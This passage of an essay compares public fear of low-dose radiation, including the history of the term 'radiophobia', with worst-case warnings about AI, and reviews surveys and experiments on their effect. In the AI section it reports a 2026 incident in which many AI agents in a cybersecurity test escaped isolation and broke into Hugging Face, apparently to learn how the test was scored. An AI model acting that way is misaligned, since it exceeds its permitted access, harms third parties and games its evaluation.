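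How much harm to attribute to Fukushima therefore depends on which plan Germany would have followed without the accident. Under Merkel's extension, the average reactor would have run about 12 years longer, while under the 2002 law, mainly the oldest reactors would have run longer, by a few years. Jarvis and colleagues compare the closures with a Germany that kept its reactors running, so they measure the cost of the phaseout, not the cost of a panic in 2011.

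Fear still played a part, since Merkel had supported nuclear power and no new fact about German reactors emerged in the days before she suspended the oldest ones. But an important state election was due that month, and Deschenes traces German opposition to a movement that began in the 1970s and helped to found the Green party. He also notes that reactor accidents are visible and memorable, whereas nobody can link a death from air pollution to a particular power station. That point fits the research on dread, but it concerns fear of catastrophes more than fear of small doses.

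Japan had better reasons to stop running its reactors. A tsunami had destroyed a plant whose owner had underestimated the danger, and other plants stood on similar coasts. Reactors shut down for routine inspections about every 13 months, and after the accident local leaders would not agree to restart them. A new regulator took over in September 2012, and its stricter rules on earthquakes, tsunamis and backup power took effect in July 2013. Owners needed years to comply, and scrapped some older reactors because the work would have cost too much.

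Courts and the regulator added to the delay. In March 2016 a court in Otsu ordered the Takahama plant to stop operating, and a higher court overturned the order a year later. In 2024 the regulator refused to let Tsuruga 2 restart because it could not rule out an active fault under the reactor.

A safety review lasting a year or two would have been sensible even if everyone in Japan had believed that 100 mSv was harmless. Leaving so many reactors idle for more than a decade is harder to justify, and public distrust helps explain why it happened. Either country could have made its decision without believing that every small dose is dangerous. The no-safe-dose message could have strengthened opposition, but these studies of closures offer no evidence about how much.

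### Phaseouts, restarts and public opinion

Germany closed its last three reactors on 15 April 2023, a few months later than planned because of the energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Their owners are dismantling them. Chancellor Friedrich Merz has called the phaseout a serious strategic mistake, but his government has not reopened any reactor.

Japan, by contrast, has been restarting reactors. It had 54 before the accident and had restarted 14 by the end of 2024. In January 2026 TEPCO restarted a reactor at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, the company's first restart since 2011.

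Taiwan closed its last reactor, at Maanshan, in May 2025. In a referendum that August, about 74% of voters supported restarting the plant if regulators found it safe. The referendum failed because Yes votes fell short of the required quarter of the electorate. Parliament had already changed the law to allow longer licences, and in November the economy ministry judged a restart feasible, subject to safety inspections. Belgium repealed its 2003 phaseout law in May 2025. It closed three reactors that year and has extended the lives of the remaining two until 2035.

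Polls have also shifted towards nuclear power. In *Asahi* newspaper surveys, 38% of Japanese people supported restarting reactors in early 2022 and 47% opposed it. A year later 51% were in favour, the first majority since the accident. In Germany, about four in five people supported the phaseout after Fukushima and again in 2015, but in an April 2023 poll for the broadcaster ARD, 59% said the final closures were wrong. The questions in the German polls differed, and someone could want to leave nuclear power eventually but not during an energy crisis. In Gallup polls, American support for nuclear power rose from 44% in 2016 to 61% in 2025.

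In Japan and Germany, public opinion shifted toward nuclear power when fuel prices rose and supplies looked insecure. People may have come to fear reactors less, or they may fear them as much as before but want the electricity more. Asking people whether to restart a reactor doesn't show which explanation is right.

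## "Radiophobia" as diagnosis, description and insult

People who think the public exaggerates the danger of reactors, scans or peaches from Fukushima often call this fear "radiophobia". The word can be a diagnosis of mental disorder, a description of someone who overestimates a risk, or an insult implying that a worry deserves no answer. Each use needs different evidence, and speakers often switch between them without saying so.

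### From X-rays to radio sets and back

In 1903 Albert Soiland, a Los Angeles doctor, gave a paper called "Radio-phobia and radio-mania". Lindberg writes that the word "radiophobia" first referred to radios and radio waves. Soiland's paper seems unlikely to have used it that way, because public broadcasting did not yet exist and he made his career in X-ray treatment. Early X-rays injured doctors and patients, and *Should the current radiation protection paradigm and its recommendations be modified* traces the public's fear of radiation to those injuries.

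Newspapers applied the word "radiophobia" to radio sets in the 1920s and 1930s. In 1931 the *Salt Lake Tribune* described it as a fear of loudspeakers, and the press reported that the film star Joan Crawford had it. Coda Story, a news site, lists later scares about microwave ovens and power lines, neither of which emits ionizing radiation.

By the late 1950s "radiophobia" meant fear of X-rays and fallout. In 1960 several American newspapers carried an article by Science Service, a news agency, suggesting that the fear came from what the National Academy of Sciences had published in 1956 about genetic hazards. So the charge that scientists frightened the public with the no-safe-dose message is almost as old as the message. According to Lindberg, Rosalyn Yalow, a Nobel laureate in medicine, accused scientists in 1988 of contributing to "radiation phobia" in a different way, by leaving exaggerated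 claims unchallenged.

### The Soviet syndrome of 1987

A medical version of the word appeared after Chernobyl. In 1987, Ilyin and Pavlovskij of the Soviet health ministry's Institute of Biophysics reported in *Radiological consequences of the Chernobyl accident in the Soviet Union* that anxiety was rising among adults in contaminated areas more than 30 km from the plant. The accident had disrupted these adults' daily lives, and they worried about their children's health. Ilyin and Pavlovskij wrote that the stress was causing "radiation phobia syndrome" in part of the population and might now threaten health more than the radiation did.

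They gave no criteria for recognising the syndrome and did not say how many people had it. On the same page, they reported no increase in "psychoneurological" disease. Chronic stress is also different from a phobia, and a parent who has to replace the family's milk and vegetables could easily be stressed without having a phobia.

Ilyin and Pavlovskij's comparison with radiation was more reasonable. They put the average dose in the most contaminated areas at 10 to 15 mSv, which by the LNT formula adds a cancer risk of between 1 in 1,800 and 1 in 1,200. Long-term stress could well do more harm than that. But the parents were worried about children, who had faced a particular danger in the spring of 1986, when radioactive iodine in some milk reached roughly 10 to 100 times the Soviet limit. Ilyin and Pavlovskij themselves reported thyroid doses of 1.5 to 2.2 gray in a few evacuated children.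 The iodine had decayed long before they wrote, so they could fairly call current exposure small. But the parents' worry proved partly right when thyroid cancers began to appear a few years later.

The paper also defended the government's conduct, stating that officials immediately told people in Pripyat to limit their time outdoors and keep their windows shut. But the psychologist Adolph Kharash writes in *A Voice from Dead Pripyat* that people opened their windows, sunbathed by the river and let their children play in contaminated water running through the streets. A local cameraman filmed families strolling that day past two policemen in full protective suits. The film supports Kharash's account and is a reason to be careful about accepting a diagnosis of the residents from specialists who wrote so favourably about the officials.

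### As a diagnosis

Under the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, DSM-5, a person with a specific phobia has a marked fear of a particular object or situation, which almost always triggers it. They avoid the object or situation or endure it with intense anxiety. The fear is out of proportion to the actual danger, taking the person's culture into account. It usually lasts at least six months, and it causes serious distress or interferes with ordinary life. The doctor must also rule out other disorders that would explain it better.

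Before 2013 the manual also required adults to recognise that their fear was excessive. An adult in Ukraine in 1987 who thought their fear of radiation was justified would not have met this requirement.

In their 1993 paper *Public Reaction to Radiation: Fear, Anxiety, or Phobia?*, the Swedish researchers Britt-Marie Drottz-Sjöberg and Lars Persson compared clinical definitions with evidence about the public. They concluded that "phobia" was the wrong name for the public's usual reactions. The later Canadian surveys also suggest this, because far more respondents saw danger in radiation from nuclear plants than in chest X-rays, and a phobia of radiation itself should extend to both. Lindberg, who defends the word, also calls it a misnomer by clinical standards.

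Surveys like these can't rule out phobias in individuals, because they don't measure whether fear stops anyone from working or leaving the house. Someone who can't enter a hospital because it contains X-ray machines might well meet the criteria.

Similar problems arise with hospital staff. *Radiation-Related Fear, Risk Perception, and Occupational Responses Among Healthcare Workers*, a research review, found no accepted diagnostic definition of "professional radiophobia". It separates fear from estimates of risk, worry about having children, protective behaviour and avoidance of work. A nurse may know little about radiation without having a phobia, and may wear a dosimeter simply because it is good practice.

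Researchers have also built a questionnaire for patients, described in *Development and psychometric evaluation of the fear of medical imaging radiation scale*. The paper calls fear of scans a "common and subtle" reaction among the general population, which is hard to reconcile with the "marked" fear that a phobia requires. Such a questionnaire can measure how afraid a patient is, but to show that the fear is excessive, researchers would also have to estimate the patient's risk.

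### As a description of a gap

Lindberg defines radiophobia, without calling anyone ill, as people's relationship with radiation when there is "a clear mismatch" between its actual and perceived effects on health. In *Radiophobia*, Lindberg and Archer (2021) conclude that the word should become obsolete because it is used to ostracise people, but that the concept can still help to explain why experts and the public disagree so sharply. They attribute this disagreement to mental shortcuts and powerful images of radiation, and they call public discomfort with nuclear plants rational despite the industry's safety record.

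The best argument for keeping the concept of radiophobia is that overestimating a risk can hurt people. Some Greek women ended wanted pregnancies after doses of less than 1 mSv, and doctors and researchers need a term for such mistakes. But "rational" is a strange word for beliefs that Lindberg and Archer attribute partly to biases, since mental shortcuts can make a belief understandable without making it accurate.

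The definition is also too broad because it covers mismatches in either direction. It would include a householder who ignores high radon levels, though nobody would call that person radiophobic.

An even odder example comes from the villages around Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, where the Soviet Union carried out more than 450 nuclear tests. *Mutual aid and self‑sufficiency are key to life* (Stawkowski, 2026) describes residents who call themselves mutants and believe that their bodies now depend on radiation. "Clean air is our death," they told Stawkowski, an anthropologist. A 78-year-old man said that people who move to the city survive for two years at most. No evidence supports this belief, but it leads people to stay near the test site. Because of this clear mismatch between belief and evidence, they have radiophobia by Lindberg's definition, even though they are afraid to leave.

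Specifying that the person *overestimates* the risk would fix this, but it would leave open who sets the "actual" risk, since specialists disagree about low doses. Works in Progress' *How to lie about radiation* (2026) argues that doses spread over time do much less harm than regulation assumes. Beyond Nuclear International's *Reframing radiation exposure as a "benefit"* (2026) accuses the NRC of ignoring independent research so that it can loosen its rules. The historian Brown, in *Chernobyl's hidden legacy* (2017), wants scientists to re-examine Soviet-era evidence of harm from low doses.

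These disputes matter more for judging moderate beliefs than extreme ones. Suppose a child receives 10 mSv. If there is a threshold above that dose, the added cancer risk is zero, while the LNT formula gives about 1 in 1,800. If the risk per unit of dose is twice as high, as the study of nuclear workers suggests, and the child is three times as sensitive as the average person, the risk is about 1 in 300. A parent's guess of 1 in 1,000 is within this range, but the belief that the child will probably get cancer from the dose would be wrong unless even the highest estimate were about 150 times too low.

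People can also agree about the size of a risk and disagree about whether to accept it. In 1988 Soviet authorities proposed a lifetime limit of 350 mSv for residents of contaminated areas, above which the state would relocate them. Ilyin was a leading defender of the limit. By the LNT formula, 350 mSv adds about a 1 in 50 chance of cancer. In 1991 Ukraine chose a limit of 70 mSv, which adds about a 1 in 260 chance. A resident who objected to the Soviet limit might have estimated the risk exactly as Ilyin did and still thought it too high. Calling that objection radiophobia would make a disagreement about what the state owed its citizens look like a mistake about health.

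### As an insult

Kharash met evacuees from Pripyat in Kyiv in January 1988. Their first request was that he and his colleagues not promote "this terrible word radiophobia". Kharash argues that calling people radiophobic meant treating their normal impulse to protect themselves as a delusion and dismissing their claims for medical care, decent food, housing and compensation. It also relieved officials of responsibility and saved the state money.

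Kharash doesn't prove that officials chose the word "radiophobia" to save money, nor can we conclude from the evacuees' anger that radiation had made them ill. The poet Lyubov Sirota, who was just over thirty, told him that she no longer had the energy to clean her floors. In a 2002 review of research on Chernobyl, Pastel, a US Army officer, described widespread syndromes of fatigue, poor memory and aching joints. They occurred in areas of both high and low contamination and did not appear to increase with dose, so radiation was probably not their direct cause. Patients with such symptoms still need care whatever the cause, and "radiophobia" could be used as a reason to refuse it.

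In *Life Exposed* (2002), the anthropologist Adriana Petryna studied how much depended on such diagnoses. In Ukraine, sick people had to link their illness to Chernobyl to qualify for certain benefits, so a psychological explanation could cost them a pension. This requirement also gave patients a reason to blame radiation. The official denials and the later official counts of victims are therefore both poor evidence of how many people radiation harmed.

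In *The Politics of Invisibility* (2014), Olga Kuchinskaya argues that radiation in Belarus became hard for the public to see partly because of choices about what to measure, study and discuss. If officials attribute illness to fear, they have less reason to pay for research on doses. Even if the Chernobyl Forum was right that mental health was the accident's largest public health problem, officials could use its conclusion as a reason to fund less of this research.

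In Kazakhstan, Soviet doctors ran secret clinics that tracked illness among people near the nuclear test site while pretending to treat diseases caught from animals. Stawkowski reports that doctors told patients their "unsanitary lifestyles" were to blame. *Radiophobia had to be reinvented* (Stawkowski, 2017) describes how, after the Soviet Union collapsed, Kazakh officials used the word "radiophobia" about people who worried about fallout, which added to the stigma they already faced.

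Some doctors still keep information from the villagers. The University of South Carolina (2026) describes a local physician who doesn't tell patients about the dangers of radiation, partly because "It's not like they would understand" the research. Without that information, villagers rely on their own remedies, such as boiling water for longer "for the radiation", which doesn't remove caesium or strontium.

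Aya Hirata Kimura's *Radiation Brain Moms and Citizen Scientists* (2016) describes similar treatment of Japanese mothers after Fukushima. The last character of *hōshanō*, the Japanese word for radioactivity, sounds the same as the character for "brain", and people used the pun to mock mothers who worried about food. Critics also accused them of hurting farmers by spreading rumours. Kimura points out that society expects women to keep their families' food safe, then ridicules them for taking the job too seriously. Some citizens responded by setting up their own laboratories to test food, which seems reasonable.

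*Radiation worse than caves and spiders* (Koldobskiy, 2019), a column in the newspaper of Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear company, compares radiophobia to the fear of spiders but adds that nobody uses spiders to organise mass protests. The comparison treats protesters as either frightened or manipulated, and leaves out those who object to the cost of reactors or the lack of a place for their waste. People can call someone radiophobic, or a "doomer" in arguments about AI, instead of answering what they have said.

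Officials can dismiss people in this way even when the evidence supports the officials' position. People in Siberia's Altai region worry about debris from rockets launched at Baikonur, and Russian scientists have called this "raketophobia". *Perceptions of risk in the post-Soviet world* (2010) reports that extensive research had found no evidence for the health concerns. But it also examines why people were worried, which the label doesn't explain.

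### A mother who refuses tested food

Consider a mother near Fukushima who won't give her six-year-old local food, although it has passed official tests. Suppose the child would otherwise eat 200 kg of it a year, containing 10 becquerels of caesium per kilogram, a tenth of the legal limit:

200 kg × 10 Bq/kg = 2,000 Bq, or about 0.026 mSv

The LNT formula puts the added cancer risk from a year of this food at about 1 in 700,000, or 1 in 230,000 if the child is three times as sensitive as average. As with the Fukushima peaches, that is a small reason to buy food from elsewhere, but it is enough if the other food costs no more. The case is harder if she spends money the family can't spare, or keeps the child away from school lunches and friends' houses.

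A mother's decision to buy vegetables from elsewhere isn't enough to diagnose her with radiophobia. A doctor would have to ask whether local food terrifies her, how long the fear has lasted, and whether it is harming her life or her child's. The doctor should also check for depression, which was common among evacuees. If she has a phobia, the usual treatment is to help her face what she fears in small steps, with her consent. Most mothers who shop this way would not need treatment.

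If "radiophobia" describes a gap, someone should find out what she thinks the risk is before correcting her. If she says 1 in 100,000, she is close enough, and more lessons about radiation would waste her time. If she thinks the child will probably get cancer, the calculation above could help her. In *Risk, “Radiophobia,” and Social Learning*, Shasko, Neetz and colleagues (2022) look to social learning, in which changes in individuals' understanding and behaviour spread to their communities. For instance, parents might test food from their own kitchens together. Officials could learn from this too, because families may eat wild mushrooms, which can exceed the limit and aren't tested as shop food is.

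She may also accept the calculation but distrust the measurements. In that case she needs results from a laboratory she trusts, and explaining the sievert to her again won't help.

Calling a mother "radiophobic" as an insult implies that nobody has to do anything for her. The school can ignore her request to see the test results for its lunches, and she will probably keep packing her own. If she tells other parents that local produce is poisonous, the farmers have a fair complaint. They can answer her with years of test results, which would also be useful to the other parents.

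## Worst-case claims about AI and their effect on public fear

Theodore Rockwell blamed nuclear engineers for teaching the public to fear their own technology. AI researchers face a similar complaint, because some of them warn that the systems they build could kill everyone. *Big bang, low bar*, an article on assessing catastrophic risks in public, quotes a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that dismissed such warnings as "fearmongering narratives". Whether the comparison with radiation is fair depends on what the warnings claim and how people react to them.

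### What the warnings claim

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, released a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside preventing pandemics and nuclear war. The signers included the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

The statement on AI extinction included no probability and no date. Someone could agree with it and still think extinction unlikely, just as governments work to prevent nuclear war without expecting one. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) had a stronger headline that put the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War". In 1956 the National Academy of Sciences also introduced a measured report on radiation with a more alarming press release.

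Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, made a much bolder claim in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The title leaves out their conditions. Lawfare quotes the full thesis, which is that if anyone builds an artificial superintelligence using "anything remotely like current techniques" and today's understanding of AI, then "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die." Soares repeated the conditions on the podcast Clearer Thinking. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) describes losing control of such a system as the default outcome in their argument. The claim doesn't cover the chatbots people use now, or rule out that better methods might one day be safe.

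The well-known warning about AI that comes closest to the form of "no safe dose" is an open letter from early 2023 that called for a six-month pause in developing new systems. Entrepreneur's *Read This Terrifying One-Sentence Statement About AI’s Threat to Humanity* quotes the letter's warning about digital minds that nobody can "understand, predict, or reliably control". The signers pointed out that nobody had shown how to make such systems safe, much as nobody has shown a threshold for radiation, but they did not claim that every AI system does some harm.

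### How the logic differs from "no safe dose"

The LNT model usually describes small risks spread over many people. If it is right about the 55 deaths among 10 million people who each receive 0.1 mSv, the true number will probably be between 40 and 70, and everyone else will carry on as before. Now suppose that AI has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing human extinction:

8 billion people × 1/1,000 = 8 million expected deaths

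The same multiplication turns a 1 in 1,000 chance of human extinction into 8 million expected deaths, but either everyone would die or nobody would die from this cause. Survivors of a reactor accident can study what went wrong and change the rules, which nobody could do after extinction. That is a good reason to take precautions before the evidence is complete. But the right amount of precaution depends heavily on whether the probability is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a billion, and this reasoning doesn't help anyone decide which it is.

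Radiation dose also has a unit, so a doctor who tells a patient that no dose is safe can add the dose from a scan and the risk the formula gives for it. AI has no equivalent unit. Some laws use the amount of computation used to train a model as a cutoff, but developers keep finding ways to make models more capable with the same amount, and nobody knows how the danger changes with it.

The probabilities people quote for an AI catastrophe are opinions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) cites a 2023 survey that asked 1,321 AI researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, so a minority gave much higher figures. A journalist who wants to put a warning about AI in proportion has only such guesses to use.

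The evidence also differs, because radiation scientists extrapolated from cancers observed after large doses to the effects of small ones, while people who warn about AI extrapolate to a catastrophe from arguments and from incidents that killed nobody. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluator METR reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 700 agents had joined the attack, and that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored. This is good evidence that AI agents can escape isolation and work together in ways their developers did not intend. The argument that AI could kill everyone requires several further steps that the incident does not support.

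In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) object that a book with such a title ought to contain far more evidence. They have an interest here, since their critics say that their work on AI will destroy the world, but the objection is reasonable. LNT has a milder version of this problem at very small doses, but researchers can at least check its straight line against studies of nuclear workers. A comparable check for AI would test whether systems become harder to control as they become more capable.

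Yudkowsky and Soares also assume something like a threshold, whereas LNT has none. They predict extinction from superintelligence, not a small extinction risk from each minor improvement in a chatbot. But nobody knows how capable a system would have to be to reach that threshold, so developers can't use it as a safety limit.

### Where AI falls on dread and unknown risk

In psychometric research, people rate AI somewhat as they rated nuclear power in 1978. Carbone, Marcatto and colleagues (2025), in *Perceiving Digital Threats and Artificial Intelligence*, had 300 Italian workers, about half of them in IT, rate seven digital hazards on nine scales similar to those from the 1978 study. Generative AI was the only hazard to score high on both dread risk and unknown risk. Malware, phishing and identity theft also scored high on dread, but the workers felt they understood them.

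Yet the same workers rated generative AI and internet browsing as the least risky of the seven. For any one hazard, people who dreaded it more tended to think it riskier, so the low rating for AI is surprising. The questionnaire's wording may explain it. Generative AI was described as software such as ChatGPT that produces text and images, not as a superintelligence, while most of the other hazards were crimes or attacks. The workers compared AI only with other digital hazards, so the study can't show whether people dread it as much as they dread a nuclear reactor.

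American surveys have measured worry more often than dread. Rafe, Baitullah and Das (2026), in *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception*, sorted 5,255 American adults into four groups by their answers to nine questions about AI. The most worried group, "Extreme Alarm", made up 29%. People who worried more about AI also saw speeding and drunk driving as bigger problems where they lived. Rafe and colleagues attribute this to worldviews that shape how people see many risks. Some respondents may also just tend to choose the more worried answer. Either way, warnings about AI can't fully explain their alarm.

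Travis M.'s *Study Report* describes an October 2025 survey of 403 Americans that covered 16 possible concerns about AI. Misinformation ranked highest, followed by scams and authoritarian control. Superintelligence was in a large middle group, and suffering by AI systems ranked last. People who worried about one thing tended to worry about the rest, and a single factor accounted for about half of the variation in their answers. More respondents were highly concerned about AI's effects on society (55%) than about its effects on their own lives (35%).

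People may also doubt that AI researchers are careful. TUN's *AI Perceived More Negatively Than Climate or General Science, Study Finds* reports on a national survey in which negative views of AI science came mainly from a fear of unintended consequences. This fear resembles the "uncontrollable" part of dread risk.

### Do extinction warnings crowd out other worries?

The *Nature* editors wanted people to stop talking about a future doomsday because AI already does harm. Their argument depends on the assumption that attention to one danger reduces attention to another. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested that assumption in three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. All the participants were American except 1,500 Britons in the second experiment.

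One group read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity's survival, each with an opening passage. Others read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the texts would differ in content but not in tone.

The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. If the answers had a standard deviation of a little over one point, as is common on such scales, these effects were about 0.2 standard deviations. Precautionary advice about phone masts had an effect of roughly that size.

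Concern about present harms did not consistently fall. In the second experiment, people who had read the extinction headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. In the third experiment, which had more participants, they rated it 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily have been chance. All the groups in that experiment thought present harms were more likely than existential ones.

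*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* quotes a post in which Hoes called extinction warnings "sci-fi doom", and notes that any bias she had would have favoured the opposite result. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi says that public debate shouldn't be "either-or". The finding is strong evidence that a few headlines don't make people forget present harms, but weaker evidence about newspapers and parliaments. Their space and time are limited, so more attention to extinction could still leave less for algorithmic bias.

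### Which warnings move people

Campaigners have instead studied what makes people act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. The researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, the Centre for Future Generations and the agency Blue State. They think human extinction from AI is a real danger and want the public to demand regulation.

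Participants compared messages on six themes, with three messages per theme: children, jobs, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 rounds, they saw four messages and chose the most and the least compelling. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk did worst. Existential risk ranked last or second to last in most groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

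This method only ranks messages against each other. A message that frightens people badly can still come last, perhaps because they see nothing they can do about the danger. The study therefore shows that warnings of extinction are a poor way to recruit supporters, but it doesn't show that they leave people calm.

Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and have no personal experience of an AI catastrophe. The first explanation fits badly with their own report that public interest in AI regulation rose after news of teenagers who had killed themselves following conversations with chatbots, since those stories are also reminders of death. The lack of experience is a more convincing explanation. They argue that the 1983 television film *The Day After* could change minds about nuclear war because viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima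 and many remembered bombed cities, whereas there are no such pictures of an AI catastrophe.

Social Change Lab, a British group that studies social movements, reached a similar result in 2026 with 3,467 British adults. Extinction was the least effective topic for getting them to act. The group had sought money for such research in *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, so it too was looking for messages that work. Autonomous weapons are easier to picture than a superintelligence, and Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* reports that the group found them to be the issue most likely to make people see AI as a threat.

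### An evening at Harvard

A longer and more personal warning may affect people more than a headline does. On 11 March 2026 Soares gave a 13-minute talk about the book at Harvard University, followed by a 35-minute conversation with Greg Kestin, a physicist there, and questions from the audience. Kestin raised counterarguments, for example that language models might understand human values because they learn from human writing. The two men then published the survey results together, so Soares was measuring the effect of his own talk.

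About 180 people came, and 89 answered the questions both before and after. They estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies went ahead largely unimpeded. People chose from seven ranges, and the median rose by one range, from 50% to 70%. The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 didn't change their answer.

The table shows how the change depended on what people already knew. It leaves out one person who had heard nothing about the subject.

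| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Newcomers also gained the most confidence in their answers. The groups had started with similar estimates, so the most likely explanation is that only some people had heard the arguments before. The experts' drop comes from two people, too few to draw a conclusion from. *Between AI fear and digital agency*, an experiment on AI-generated political content, likewise found that exposure raised sensitivity to risk most among people who knew less about AI.

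There was no control group, and people who have just heard a speaker may feel some pressure to agree with him, even in an anonymous poll. The audience was also unusual. Before Soares spoke, its median estimate was already ten times that of the AI researchers in the 2023 survey, although his question, unlike the survey's, assumed that nobody would restrain the companies. The results show that an hour of argument can change interested people's estimates somewhat, at least immediately afterward.

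### What a real incident changed

In the summer of 2026 the research firm Engagious ran focus groups with conservative and liberal men and women, who used dials to react to scripts about AI. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) names no sponsor and gives no number of participants. Its aim is fairly clear, since it presents a "compelling narrative in support of safety guardrails" as its main finding and describes the script in favour of AI as the opposition's.

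The July script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, as the reason to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the August sessions, Engagious replaced these warnings with an account of the Hugging Face break-in. Most participants had not heard of the break-in, many were horrified, and catastrophic risks now seemed plausible to them.

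This makes sense, because a break-in that happened is better evidence than an executive's opinion. But Engagious changed other things between the rounds. The August script included an admission that the danger sounded like science fiction, and it left out an earlier claim that AI makes people dumber. Without numbers or random assignment, nobody can tell how much of the difference the incident caused. Participants also began to mention *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*, so people may associate AI warnings with images from old films, much as they associated radiation warnings with images of the bomb.

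### Polls in late 2026

Many people say they worry about extinction from AI, which seems odd if extinction is such a weak message. Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026) reports a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll in which 73% of Americans were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) found that 64% of American adults thought AI was developing too fast, including majorities of both parties, while 8% thought it was developing too slowly.

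Question wording accounts for some of the gap. YouGov found in 2023 that people are more likely to say a possible cause of extinction concerns them when the question names it. Far fewer people pick AI when they have to choose between causes. Rethink Priorities (2024) cites a 2023 YouGov poll in which respondents could pick up to three likely causes of human extinction. About 17% picked AI, compared with 55% for nuclear war and 38% for climate change. In Rethink Priorities' own poll from April 2023, only 4% named AI as the most likely cause. These figures are old, and more people might well pick AI now.

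People who say they are "concerned" about AI can also hold very different beliefs. When Rethink Priorities asked Americans for the probability that AI would cause extinction by 2100, the most common answer was about 1%, though the median was around 15%. Someone who puts the chance at 1% has good reason to be concerned, but can be so without expecting extinction or feeling anxious about it.

The AP-NORC question is broader still, because people may think AI is moving too fast for reasons such as jobs, schools or electricity bills. Neither poll can show how much of the concern came from worst-case framing, because by the autumn Americans had also had months to hear about the Hugging Face attack and to use AI themselves.

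### Anxiety, and whether it lasts

Concern in a poll differs from anxiety. *Perceived AI empowerment and threat*, a study of university students, measures the perceived threat from AI as a judgement about harmful consequences and treats fear separately. *Perception of AI-induced occupational replacement risk and withdrawal behavior* describes AI anxiety as a general emotional response, which a person can have without a view about their own job. Most research on warnings has measured the judgement of threat.

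Nobody seems to have tested whether a warning of extinction makes people anxious for weeks or months. Hoes and Gilardi asked about feelings towards AI in their second experiment, but their main results concern how capable, likely and serious people thought the risks were. They also let each person take part only once, so the three experiments can't show whether the effect of the headlines faded. Kestin and Soares questioned their audience only on the night. The horrified participants in the Engagious groups are the closest to evidence of fear, but they were reacting to news of a real attack.

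Michaelides (2026), in *Is AI Really Putting Your Job At Risk*, writes that constant predictions of job losses are causing a damaging cycle of anxiety and self-doubt among workers. This is a trade publication article about unemployment, so it isn't evidence about the effects of extinction warnings, although repeated exposure could plausibly matter for both kinds of warning.

King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* reports a June 2026 survey of 2,055 British adults, in which 42% said they deliberately limited their use of AI. Their main reasons were privacy and security, and some of them were positive about AI.

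Researchers could settle much of this with an inexpensive experiment, giving a warning to people chosen at random and asking a month later how often they had felt nervous or hopeless, as the Fukushima survey did. The effects might differ from those of radiation warnings, because a frightened person can refuse an X-ray or leave a town but can't escape a superintelligence in a similar way. People would then have fewer ways to do harm by overreacting, but the fear could be harder to live with. They might give up on a career, or they might postpone having children, as some Italian couples did in 1986.

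## Trust, policy and the charge of overreaction in the AI debate

Much of the damage in the case of radiation came from governments and companies hiding accidents, closing reactors and keeping people away from their homes. Worst-case claims about AI could likewise change whom people trust and which laws they want, even if most people stay calm.

### Whom Americans trust on AI

Americans trust scientists on AI more than they trust politicians. Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026) reports a poll from late May 2026 in which 54% trusted independent scientists "a lot" or "some" to make decisions about AI, compared with 41% for state governments and 36% for Congress. For the heads of AI companies, 13% trusted them "a lot" (not comparable with the earlier figures, which include "some"), and 34% did not trust them at all. Similarly, most Canadians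 had little trust in the government on low-dose radiation, but few distrusted scientists.

In a survey by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, 15% of Americans trusted AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) found that 27% trusted businesses in general at least somewhat to use AI responsibly. That was down from 31% in 2025 but above the levels of 2023 and 2024. Extinction warnings became prominent in 2023, so trust rose for two years while people were hearing them.

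Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) found that 67% of Americans had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, compared with 59% who had little or none in companies to develop and use it responsibly. From 2024 to 2026, the share with little or no confidence in the government fell from 70% to 61% among Republicans and rose from 54% to 74% among Democrats. The presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican during that time, so these answers probably depend more on who is in office than on anything people have heard about AI.

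### Companies that warn and sell

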